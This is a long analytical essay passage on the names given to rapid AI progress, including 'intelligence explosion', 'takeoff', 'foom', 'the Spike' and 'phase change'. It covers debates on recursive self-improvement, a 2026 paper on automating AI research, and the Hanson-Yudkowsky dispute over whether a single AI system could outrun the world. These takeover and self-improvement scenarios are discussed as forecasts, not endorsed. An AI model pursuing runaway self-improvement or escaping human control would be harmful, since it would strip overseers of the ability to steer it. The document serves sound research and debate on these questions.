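Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to fall to nearly zero. Redesigning the software tools around a model might take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore considers a trajectory with several phases quite plausible. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as machines take over and generations get shorter. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as ability approaches a limit. "Explosion" would be a fair name for the period in which the growth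 rate rises, but not for the whole trajectory.

People living through such a period would find it hard to tell what was coming. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never lead to infinity. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an approach to infinity unless one already knows the form of the equation. He also warns that the process could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, society would face a decade of progress every year.

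### Faster or smarter

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level, from a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources. A speed explosion might happen without an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If the computers running it speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the simulation run faster until they can no longer follow it, and eventually they may not be able to tell it from random noise. Neither group observes any increase in intelligence.

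Speeding up a mind without speeding up its surroundings is different, since the mind has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects this has a limit too, because a mind can only get so much out of limited information. In some settings, such as noughts and crosses, a mind that already plays perfectly can't improve by running faster.

He also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. His preferred measure scores an agent between 0 and 1 according to how well it achieves goals across all possible environments. On that scale an explosion looks impossible, though humans may be so far below the top that the climb would feel like one. A change of scale can also create an infinity. If a chess program's score, s, rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − s) goes to infinity at the same moment, though the program plays the same moves on either scale. Ord's practical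 example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making them, even if it can only do a narrow range of tasks.

Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster, and finds it plausible that machines could be much more intelligent than humans. He leaves open whether the result would count as an intelligence explosion. The recent economic models don't settle this, because their variable A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord says they describe a "labour explosion", with ever more researchers of roughly human ability. Such a workforce could presumably find ways to make its members smarter, but the models don't include that step, so they support the word "explosion" better than the word "intelligence".

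### A phrase without a picture

Ord calls the process itself "recursive self-improvement", a term he credits to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky. "Recursive" is a programmer's word for a procedure that calls itself. The phrase doesn't suggest a blast or imply anything about speed, violence or where the process ends. "Self" is slightly misleading, because in most accounts a system builds a successor instead of altering itself, though Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement.

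He also counts cases where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could claim a "larval" version of it. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see a more mundane change, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups could accept that AI is helping to improve AI, but they disagree about whether the loop will strengthen itself.

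That disagreement can in principle be tested by measuring research effort and the resulting progress, then checking whether the returns are above the threshold. Ord's argument limits what such a test could prove, but he accepts that returns above the threshold would be evidence for an explosion and returns below it evidence against. Access to the data may be a bigger problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies, who see more of the relevant data but also have more reason to believe in their products.

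### The warning of September 2026

Chan's team published its paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The team defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". This is a more modest idea than Good's. It doesn't require an infinity or a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and it specifies roughly how fast the change must be.

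Ord calls the mechanism recursive self-improvement, though Chan and his co-authors mostly write of "automating AI R&D" and "a recursive feedback loop". AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it further. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and his co-authors estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at similar running costs, one company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. They report Anthropic's own figure that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

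They also list things that might prevent an explosion, including diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The limited evidence on computing power suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. A training run can take three months or more, which would set a minimum for Ord's generation time. Developers might get round this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but the authors say it is unclear how far that can go.

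The paper's title is a question, and the paper claims only that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. It says that productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold", though newer systems are probably getting close. This is a fair reading of the evidence it cites.

Their policy proposals fit the image of a reactor better than that of a bomb. They want governments to develop ways to "steer and constrain" an explosion, such as limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period and the option to pause particular research workloads. But they end by warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", which relies on the image of ignition. By their definition, an explosion could last for months, so governments might still have time to act, but only if they had prepared.

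Some of the caution disappeared in the press. Olson (2026) wrote in the Axios report *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, though he added further down that the authors consider it far from certain. He also explained recursive self-improvement as AI systems improving themselves "rapidly", which gives the plain phrase some of the speed that "explosion" implies. Stan (2026) wrote in *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web, that automated research "could set off" an explosion, and noted that the authors were writing in a personal capacity.

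Translators and headline writers changed the image as well as the degree of certainty. InfoCom's Greek headline, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), refers to a "possible" intelligence explosion. HotNews.ro's Romanian headline, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, drops "intelligence" and adds "dangerous". A Russian report, mk.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), adds "swift" in the headline. Its version of the authors' closing warning refers to an "information explosion", and another sentence refers to an "intellectual take-off".

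## "Takeoff" and "foom"

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it "hard" if it is abrupt and "soft" if it is gradual. Economists used the word decades earlier. In 1956, the economic historian W. W. Rostow described a "take-off into self-sustained growth", which became the third of five stages in his book *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). In his account, a country in take-off raises productive investment from about 5 per cent of national income to over 10 per cent, and a few manufacturing industries grow very fast. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783. The economist Simon Kuznets objected that the records of most countries showed no such sudden rise in investment.

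Rostow's take-off led to steady growth of a few per cent a year. Writers on AI kept the idea of self-sustaining growth, but many expect it to keep speeding up.

### Hard and soft

It is unclear who first applied the word "takeoff" to superhuman intelligence. Vinge used "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" on 16 September 1998, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list. Vinge didn't define the terms, so he probably expected readers to know what he meant. Four days earlier, in the discussion that Hanson had started, Yudkowsky wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time".

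Vinge also ranked the possibilities. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff" in a network of many small computing processes. The second most likely was that no singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. He ranked the growth of humanity and its machines into a single superorganism lower, and thought this takeoff would probably be very "gentle". When Vinge spoke on the subject in 1982, an audience member said that this version had happened centuries ago.

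The terms soon became common. Yudkowsky (2002), in *singularity logic loop*, answered a correspondent who recalled people discussing "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." at the Extro 5 conference. The correspondent asked "hard takeoff fans" whether he had correctly described the hardest version he knew, in which an AI writes all the remaining software itself in the last few minutes.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years. He defined a hard takeoff as one that may last less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors.

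### The aircraft and its pilot

"Takeoff" evokes an aircraft that gathers speed along a runway, leaves the ground at a recognisable moment and climbs towards a destination somebody has chosen. The runway suggests a build-up that anyone can watch, but Vinge's hard takeoff has no such build-up.

The moment of liftoff fits better. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so an airliner that needs 260 kilometres an hour to fly has only a quarter of the necessary lift at 130. It accelerates smoothly, yet goes from rolling to flying within a second or two. Smooth progress in AI could likewise pass a threshold, such as the one at which improvements start to produce further improvements, and change the course of events.

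The adjectives "hard" and "soft" are more misleading. In aviation they usually describe landings, and a hard landing can damage the aircraft. A reader who carries this over will take "hard" to mean harmful and "soft" to mean safe, though the words are supposed to describe speed. Vinge did link speed with danger, and found it "very difficult to muster optimism about a hard takeoff", but he gave reasons. A hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or as the climax of an arms race, and be over before anyone could plan a response.

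Vinge compared the onset of a hard takeoff of that kind to an avalanche or an earthquake, which no one controls, whereas the image of an aircraft implies a pilot. He had already used the avalanche in his 1993 paper to make the more hopeful point that small things set off even the largest avalanche, so people have some freedom to choose the starting conditions. In 2005 he suggested using that freedom to work on amplifying human intelligence, which might not slow the transition but would give researchers a better chance of keeping up with it.

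### Templeton's case for "The Takeoff"

Templeton complained about "singularity" in 2004 and later proposed replacing it with "The Takeoff" in *Better word than "singularity"* (Templeton, 2008). He argued that most people know the word, that nobody would mistake the metaphor for a real aircraft, and that specialists were already talking about hard and soft takeoffs. He also thought the image was close to the truth, since a takeoff is a departure from the ground "into a whole new realm, with a sudden acceleration". The word can also mean something like a rip-off, but he didn't expect this to matter much.

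One reader found the name bland and suggested "paradigm shift". Templeton answered that marketing departments had reduced that phrase to mean "A minor new release of our product". He rejected "The Acceleration" as too mild, because a name should suggest a break, and admitted that "The Takeoff" might be too mild as well. He expected upheaval and briefly considered "The Upheave", but it suggested vomiting.

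A bigger problem than mildness is that "The Takeoff" describes the speed of the change but not whether anyone can understand the result. Templeton was trying to name a change that people could not understand even if someone explained it to them. He wrote that a hunter-gatherer from Java could get an education and live in modern society, but a *Homo erectus* could not. In a takeoff, the passengers know where they are going, and people on the ground can follow the flight on radar. The earlier objections to Vinge's "wall" make this omission look like an advantage, but it also means that "The Takeoff" is not really a replacement for the word Templeton disliked.

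The "sudden acceleration" is also doubtful. An airliner accelerates hardest near the start of its run and has stopped accelerating by the time it cruises. "Takeoff" can therefore suggest growth that levels off, which "explosion" and "singularity" do not. That may be part of why the word can describe a change in progress. Altman could write in 2025 that "the takeoff has started" without claiming that there had been a sudden jump.

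### The sound of one system

"Foom" is roughly synonymous with "hard takeoff". AISafety.info, an introductory website, suggests that it may imitate the sound of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 that made the word well known. The foreword presents the question as whether AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Much of the argument, however, was about whether the improvement would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

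Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to do so until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds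 should do any better if UberTool is implausible.

He also listed what affects how far one competitor can get ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when rivals can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Farming and industry spread without giving one group control of the world, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaks.

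Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. People have invented writing and science, but they still think with the same brain structures as the first farmers. Engelbart's tools didn't change those structures, but a self-improving AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the improving.

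Hanson replied that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't give you the wisdom to do it usefully. He also thought Yudkowsky's theory fitted history badly, because it seemed to imply that writing had led to farming, when few early farmers could write and writing did little to improve their crops. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into him. He thought that farming had led to cities, where people then invented writing.

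Later work strengthens Yudkowsky's side. If Chan's team is right about how many AI researchers one company could run, a single firm could contain the large community that Engelbart lacked. The secrecy that most of Field's interviewees expected would also reduce the leaks that Hanson's argument relied on. But several companies might automate their research at about the same time, so one might not get far ahead of the others.

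The word "foom" obscures what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. It imitates the sound of one thing swelling while its surroundings stay the same, so anyone who asks whether AI will "go foom" has already pictured a single system outrunning the world. Because Hanson answered no, he can seem to expect nothing dramatic. Yet Yudkowsky attributed to him a forecast of an economy that doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times as large after a year. Yudkowsky considered that too slow for a self-improving AI.

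"Hard takeoff" now carries the same assumption. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, treats "hard takeoff" and "foom" as equivalent and describes a local increase in capability. Vinge's "very hard takeoff" would hardly fit that description, since it happens in a network of small processes. According to AISafety.info, a hard takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement either, and Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary work by human researchers may produce large enough leaps in capability for one before AI can improve itself.

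### A slow takeoff by the numbers

"Fast" and "slow" became common alternatives to "hard" and "soft", and caused more trouble. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and thought even that would transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that most of the disagreement was about what happens before powerful AI arrives. He expected weaker systems to have radical effects before it did.

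He defined a slow takeoff by world output. It is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. To convert these intervals into growth rates, suppose that output grows at a constant annual rate g and doubles in T years. Then (1 + g)^T = 2, so

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

Output that doubles in four years grows by 18.9 per cent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 per cent. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

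| Time to double | Growth per year | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% | 1.3 |
| 14.5 years (the pace of 1950 to 1973) | 4.9% | 1.6 |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |

The postwar boom was the world economy's fastest long stretch of growth, at about 4.9 per cent a year in Angus Maddison's historical estimates. A "slow" takeoff requires nearly four times that rate for four years, followed by much faster growth. Growth of 10, 15, 20, 40 and then 100 per cent in five successive years would count as slow, because output would more than double in the first four. With growth of 5, 5, 5, 30 and 100 per cent, output would rise by only half in the first four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

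Anybody can check the definition against published statistics, but it can't classify the outcome that one side expects, in which world output never doubles within a year. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3 to 3,000 per cent a year without stopping at 30. In 2021, Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until everybody "falls over dead", with no period of 3,000 per cent growth.

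*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the separate problem that AI could progress gradually while output changes abruptly. Suppose AI drives a thousandth of the economy, and this part quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. After about four and a half years, total output begins its first one-year doubling. It has risen by only two-thirds in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Yet the AI part has grown at the same percentage rate throughout, and for most of that time it was too small to noticeably affect the total.

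### Continuous, smooth or soft

Sources differ widely on what "slow" means. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes a scale from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. LessWrong defines a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades and a hard one as lasting minutes to months. An AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a slow takeoff as one in which capabilities improve over months or years, and notes that people often use "slow" and "soft" interchangeably. A six-month takeoff would therefore be moderate on Bostrom's scale, hard by LessWrong's definition and slow by CeSIA's.

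The textbook also associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, but Christiano's version, the best-known one, is hyperbolic, as AISafety.info points out. Someone who learned the term from the textbook would expect much gentler growth than Christiano predicted.

*Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that the wording has wasted a lot of time and is likely to confuse policymakers, who may think a slow takeoff is a long way off when it could come sooner than a fast one. On the gradual view, developers use AI to speed up AI research well before the end, while on the abrupt view this happens mainly towards the end. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard".

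Others prefer "continuous" and "discontinuous". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* treats continuous takeoff as distinct from Christiano's slow takeoff, though the two overlap, and uses "no takeoff" for the view that annual growth will never go much above 30 per cent. Unlike "slow", "continuous" doesn't sound like "distant", but it doesn't indicate how steep the change is. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. The economic modeller Tom Davidson, whose work the post discusses, considers "slow" a misnomer. In his model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

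In mathematics, a continuous curve has no jumps, and almost any physical process looks continuous if measured often enough. The word "continuous" is therefore useful only if an author also says how large a jump would count as a discontinuity, perhaps in years of progress at the old rate.

Some recent forecasters measure AI progress directly instead of relying on the adjectives or world output. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, forecasts about a year between a "superhuman coder" and a system better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The 2026 definition by Chan's team, years of advances in "months or less", is of the same kind. Such measures could show the start of a takeoff before it affected the economy. However, they depend on information that AI companies can keep private, while governments publish figures for economic output.

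## "The Spike", "the surge" and "phase change"

Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, called the singularity "the Spike", which is also the title of his 1997 book. In Hanson's debate a year later, he explained that technology's exponential curve looks like a spike on a graph of progress against time. He offered the name again in 2004, in the comments under *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. He first considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall" there, but thought they didn't convey the acceleration of change.

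"The Spike" does convey it. The name also suggests that the line ends up almost vertical, though it doesn't indicate what the line measures.

### Curves stacked on curves

Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, describes a February 1995 talk in which Vinge responded to the objection that no single technology improves forever. Vinge accepted that growth within any one process levels off, but said that a whole field usually follows "a superposition of saturating curves". As one technology nears its limit, another takes over. Computers, for example, went from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits.

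The shape of the stack depends on how quickly each technology replaces the last. Suppose each new technology multiplies performance by ten before it flattens. If a replacement arrives every ten years, performance grows exponentially, at an average of about 26 per cent a year. If the first replacement takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the line becomes vertical after twenty years, as in Yudkowsky's series of doublings.

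For that to happen, inventors would have to find replacements at ever shorter intervals, without end. François Meyer and Jacques Vallee, whose 1975 work Sandberg describes, found growth of roughly this kind in power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting. They thought it was probably hyperbolic and made up of smaller S-curves. But they did not believe infinite growth was feasible, so they expected the growth to end in either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe.

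Broderick himself had doubts about the chart. He asked why separate breakthroughs should fall on such a neat exponential, and answered that an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line. He also rated the supposed rise of science towards a singularity 5 on a "bogosity" scale, on which the flat-Earth theory scores 10 and evolution scores zero.

Broderick was less cautious about prime numbers. The largest known prime had 909,525 digits in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999, which he took as a sign that progress in computing was speeding up. He cited an estimate of a nearly 80 per cent chance that someone would find a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. That month a volunteer found one with over four million digits. But by December 2018 the record was only about 25 million digits, so the number of digits had doubled about every five and a half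 years since June 1999. Broderick credited the earlier jump to a new project in which volunteers pooled their computers, a change of method that the searchers could make only once.

### What goes up

In *Better word than "singularity"*, Templeton called "the Spike" "just plain wrong", because a spike comes back down sharply. He thought the name suited only dystopian visions.

Such visions are plausible. In his 1995 talk, Vinge noted that exponential growth often ends in collapse, as when animals breed until they outstrip their food supply, and he hoped that humanity would avoid this. Sandberg describes a 2007 model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and others. In the model, wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to a city's population, so the city grows faster than exponentially until resources run short. It then collapses unless some innovation relaxes the limit. The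 larger the city at the start of a cycle, the sooner it needs the next innovation. A city that fails to innovate in time would look like Templeton's spike on a chart.

Broderick wanted "the Spike" to suggest a steep rise without a fall. He wrote that people can't reach the top of the curve and slide back down, yet he also wrote that "a Spike might peak in much less than a century". Templeton's objection is a good one, because the name suggests a collapse that Broderick had not argued for.

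### More's surge

Max More ended his contribution to the 1998 debate by predicting "a Surge, not a Singularity". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he instead treated the surge as one of three kinds of singularity. The first is the wall, or prediction horizon, which may move further away as people advance, even as the number of years they can see ahead shrinks. The second is the AI-singularity, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Superintelligent machines follow immediately after human-level ones, and humans have no guaranteed place. The third, which More expected, is the surge, in which progress speeds up rapidly but never approaches an infinite rate.

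According to More, a surge would still deserve to be called a "singularity", because it would be brief by historical standards and people today would largely fail to understand the result. But people could go through it in stages and at different times. For example, he thought it fairly likely that they would achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

Kurzweil replied that a surge fits exponential growth. He argued that a wall implies infinite change, whereas an exponential stays finite and only looks infinite to someone who can't keep up. He expected people to enhance themselves with technology, so they might be able to understand future changes that they couldn't follow today. He thought somebody would always understand what was happening, though it might be a superintelligence.

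He also said that an exponential starts slowly and turns explosive after "the knee of the curve", but an exponential has no such point. On any chart, the line reaches a tenth of its final height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, so extending the chart by ten years moves the apparent knee ten years later.

Kurzweil's equations show how little separates a surge from a wall. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. Leaving out the constants,

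dW/dt = V = W

which gives exponential growth. Moravec objected that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If one algorithm halves the work and a new circuit design doubles the number of components on a chip, the computer does four times as much. Moravec therefore tried V = e^W, which gives

dW/dt = e^W, so V = 1/(T − t)

where T is a date set by the starting conditions. At that date V becomes infinite. The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Kurzweil then found that he could get an infinity from his own assumption if spending on computers also grew in proportion to knowledge, because total computing power would then grow with the square of W. He concluded that the wall and the surge differ by "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

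None of these equations contains a limit, so Kurzweil's surge never slows down. More did not mention any slowing in 2002 either, but *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as saying that a surge "kind of gradually tails off or it flattens off", and that there might be a series of them. He thought "singularity" was "a little bit too 'singular'", because it implies that many technologies converge and take off at the same pace. If they don't, one might flatten before the next takes off.

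More also set out ten scenarios at that time. He combined five degrees of change, from technological decline to a full singularity, with two ways it could happen, through central direction or through a spread-out process that nobody directs. Surge and singularity were separate degrees, as they had been in 1998.

"Surge" is the more modest of the two images. Waves and crowds surge and then lose force, which suits More's later view. But a storm surge also goes back down, so Templeton's complaint about spikes applies to "surge" too. More meant that growth would slow while people kept what they had gained.

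### The brakes

More expected a surge instead of an explosion partly because of how economies work. In 1998 he argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of other people and machines, and would mostly have to work at the pace of large organisations, so its effects would spread gradually even if it appeared suddenly. Four years later he pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. As a consultant, he had seen that projects to introduce good customer relations software often failed because nobody had changed the staff's incentives.

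Kurzweil answered that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, and that slow parts of society don't hold back the fast ones. Some farmers still plough with oxen, but this hasn't slowed Intel. The example works because Intel needs nothing from those farmers, but it does need factories, electricity and customers, and chipmaking slows if any of these lag. So whether More's brakes work depends on whether the slow parts supply something the fast parts need.

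More did not claim that the brakes were very strong. His best guess for the transition was around the middle of the century, only about five years after Kurzweil's estimate of 2045. He thought the brakes might delay it by two years or by twenty. He also suggested that Kurzweil's models might understate the last stages, when practice catches up with technology. On that view, the brakes could make the change later but more abrupt, although the word "brakes" suggests a more gradual change.

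More returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. In the second, he asks whether to expect an intelligence explosion once human-level AI exists, and whether people can have accelerating change without an explosion or a prediction horizon. In 1998 he had mainly forecast how fast change would come, but now he was also asking which parts of the singularity people could choose to have.

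A reader of the August essay doubted that change was accelerating. American productivity, the reader wrote, rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. That is a fall from about 2.1 to 1.7 per cent a year. The reader also claimed that growth was faster in the earlier of any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, but this is wrong. Productivity grew faster from 1995 to 2005 than in the decade before, when businesses were still learning to use computers. More, who appears to have written the reply, agreed that recent decades give little support to a smooth exponential, but noted that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, a "phase change". A future break would be consistent with the lack of acceleration so far, but that doesn't make it evidence that a break is coming.

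### The steepest moment

Some writers identify the singularity with the inflexion point, where an S-curve is steepest. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Singularity: Generation gap*, described such a curve with the formula 1 + tanh(t), which rises from nearly 0 to nearly 2 and is steepest at t = 0. He wrote that the model doesn't specify how steep the curve is there, and that it could be "a gentle slope, or a wild near-vertical".

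"Inflexion point" is the only one of these names that makes the slowdown part of the definition. It also allows the singularity to be in the past. In his later overview, Sandberg reports that D. J. LePoire fitted an S-curve to progress in physics, with a midpoint in 1925. The physicist Sergei Kapitza's model put the inflexion point of world population in 2000, but the yearly increase was largest around 1990. Estimating an inflexion point in advance is much harder, because it depends on a limit that nobody has reached yet.

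### Ice, water and a small push

Brian Hurt, a commenter on Templeton's 2004 post, preferred "technological phase change". Ice behaves predictably until it melts, and then the water follows new rules that nobody could have worked out by extending the old ones. Hurt stressed that the change need not be instantaneous, since part of a block can be water while the rest is "stubbornly ice". More had used the same image in 2002, and expected people at different stages of the transition to live side by side.

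The image also shows how a large change can go unnoticed, though Hurt didn't mention this. Suppose a one-kilowatt heater warms a kilogram of ice from −20 °C and no heat escapes. The ice reaches 0 °C in about 42 seconds. The thermometer then doesn't move for five and a half minutes, because all the heat goes into melting the ice. After that, the water warms by a degree every four seconds. A familiar measure such as productivity could similarly stay flat during a large reorganisation.

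But "phase change" can also suggest a very sudden change. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a speck of ice starts the freezing, which then spreads through it in seconds. Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert whom Broderick quotes, expected the internet to reach a state in which "a single seed may precipitate a phase change". In his scenario, a student improves a piece of software at two in the morning, and by six it is running across the whole web. Clemmensen predicted this would happen by 1 May 2006, and it didn't. Freezing is also less sudden than he suggested. If the water starts at −10 °C, only about an eighth of it freezes at once. That releases enough heat to warm the mixture to 0 °C, and the rest freezes only as the heat escapes.

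Hanson's study of the world economy, which Sandberg summarises, gives "phase change" some historical support. Hanson found that output over the last two million years fits three successive exponentials, doubling about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each shift took less time than one doubling at the old rate. If another shift sped up growth by as much as the last two did, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Two shifts are very few to generalise from, but they show that growth can settle at a new rate that the old trend did not indicate.

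Another commenter on Templeton's post, Sam, suggested "tipping point", a term he took from the study of epidemics. A small event sets off a very fast shift, and people can usually identify the event only afterwards. An epidemic has the same kind of threshold as a nuclear chain reaction, so a small change can turn decline into growth. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, 100 new cases shrink to about 12 after twenty rounds of infection. If each infects 1.1 others, they grow to about 670. Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily produce a fast shift, because even at 1.1, new cases take about seven rounds to double.

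### One curve with several names

All these names can apply to a single curve. Suppose that machines do 0.4 per cent of the world's research in year 0, and that the ratio of machine research to human research quadruples every five years. Then the machines' share in year t, as a percentage, is

S = 100/(1 + 4^((20 − t)/5))

This is an S-curve with a limit of 100 and an inflexion point at year 20. The third column of the table gives the slope of the curve at each date.

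| Year | Machines' share (%) | Gain (percentage points a year) | Names that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Tipping point, if a small push started the growth |
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.5 | The Spike, to someone extending the trend |
| 15 | 20 | 4.4 | The surge; phase change, with humans still doing most research |
| 20 | 50 | 6.9 | Inflexion point |
| 25 | 80 | 4.4 | The surge, now tailing off; phase change, with machines doing most research |
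| 30 | 94 | 1.5 | Phase change, nearly complete |
| 40 | 99.6 | 0.1 | None; the new state has settled |

An exponential forecast of the trend is only about 6 per cent too high in year 10, but it is twice the true figure by year 20. By year 25 it reaches 398 per cent of all research, which is impossible. The growth that looked like a spike in year 10 was the early part of a surge.

The third column rises and then falls, so a chart of the speed of change would show the kind of spike Templeton described, even though the machines' share never falls. Broderick's name therefore suits a chart of speed better than a chart of progress.

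The curve's shape also depends on the scale of the chart. If the chart covers ten thousand years, these forty years take up less than half a per cent of its width, and the curve looks like a vertical step. The names don't indicate the actual speed either. Every name in the table would still fit if the ratio quadrupled every five weeks instead of every five years, which would take machines from 20 to 80 per cent of research in ten weeks.

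## "The Rapture of the nerds", "Omega Point" and "Transcension"

The names borrowed from religion describe which people rise, which stay behind, and whether they meet salvation or doom, whereas "spike", "surge" and "phase change" describe the shape of a change. Critics use "the Rapture of the nerds" as an insult. Other writers, one of them a priest, used "Omega Point" and "Transcension" seriously.

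### The Christian Rapture

Some Protestant churches, mostly American evangelical ones, teach that Christ will take his followers up to heaven in an event called the Rapture. The idea comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which he promises that dead believers will rise and living ones will join them in the clouds. The Latin translation has *rapiemur*, "we shall be snatched away", which is related to the English word "rapture". In the most popular version, believers vanish without warning, and everyone else faces the Tribulation, seven years of disasters, before Christ returns to rule.

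Most churches, including the Catholic and Orthodox ones, don't teach the popular version of the Rapture. The preacher John Nelson Darby made it widely known from the late 1820s, and an annotated Bible of 1909 helped to spread it in the United States. In 1995 Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins published *Left Behind*, the first in a best-selling series of novels about people who miss the Rapture, so readers would have easily understood the joke three years later.

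### An insult from a novel

The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" appears in *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, describes a plot in which a military force guards humanity against the Outwarders, godlike "post-humans", and secretly plans to strike first. Ellen Ngwethu, a member of the force with an obvious motive for belittling the Outwarders, uses the phrase to mock their ambitions. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not decide whether the book's protagonist was humanity's saviour or its worst mass murderer. His review also puts the phrase in brackets after "the Singularity", so the insult was being used as a synonym within about a year.

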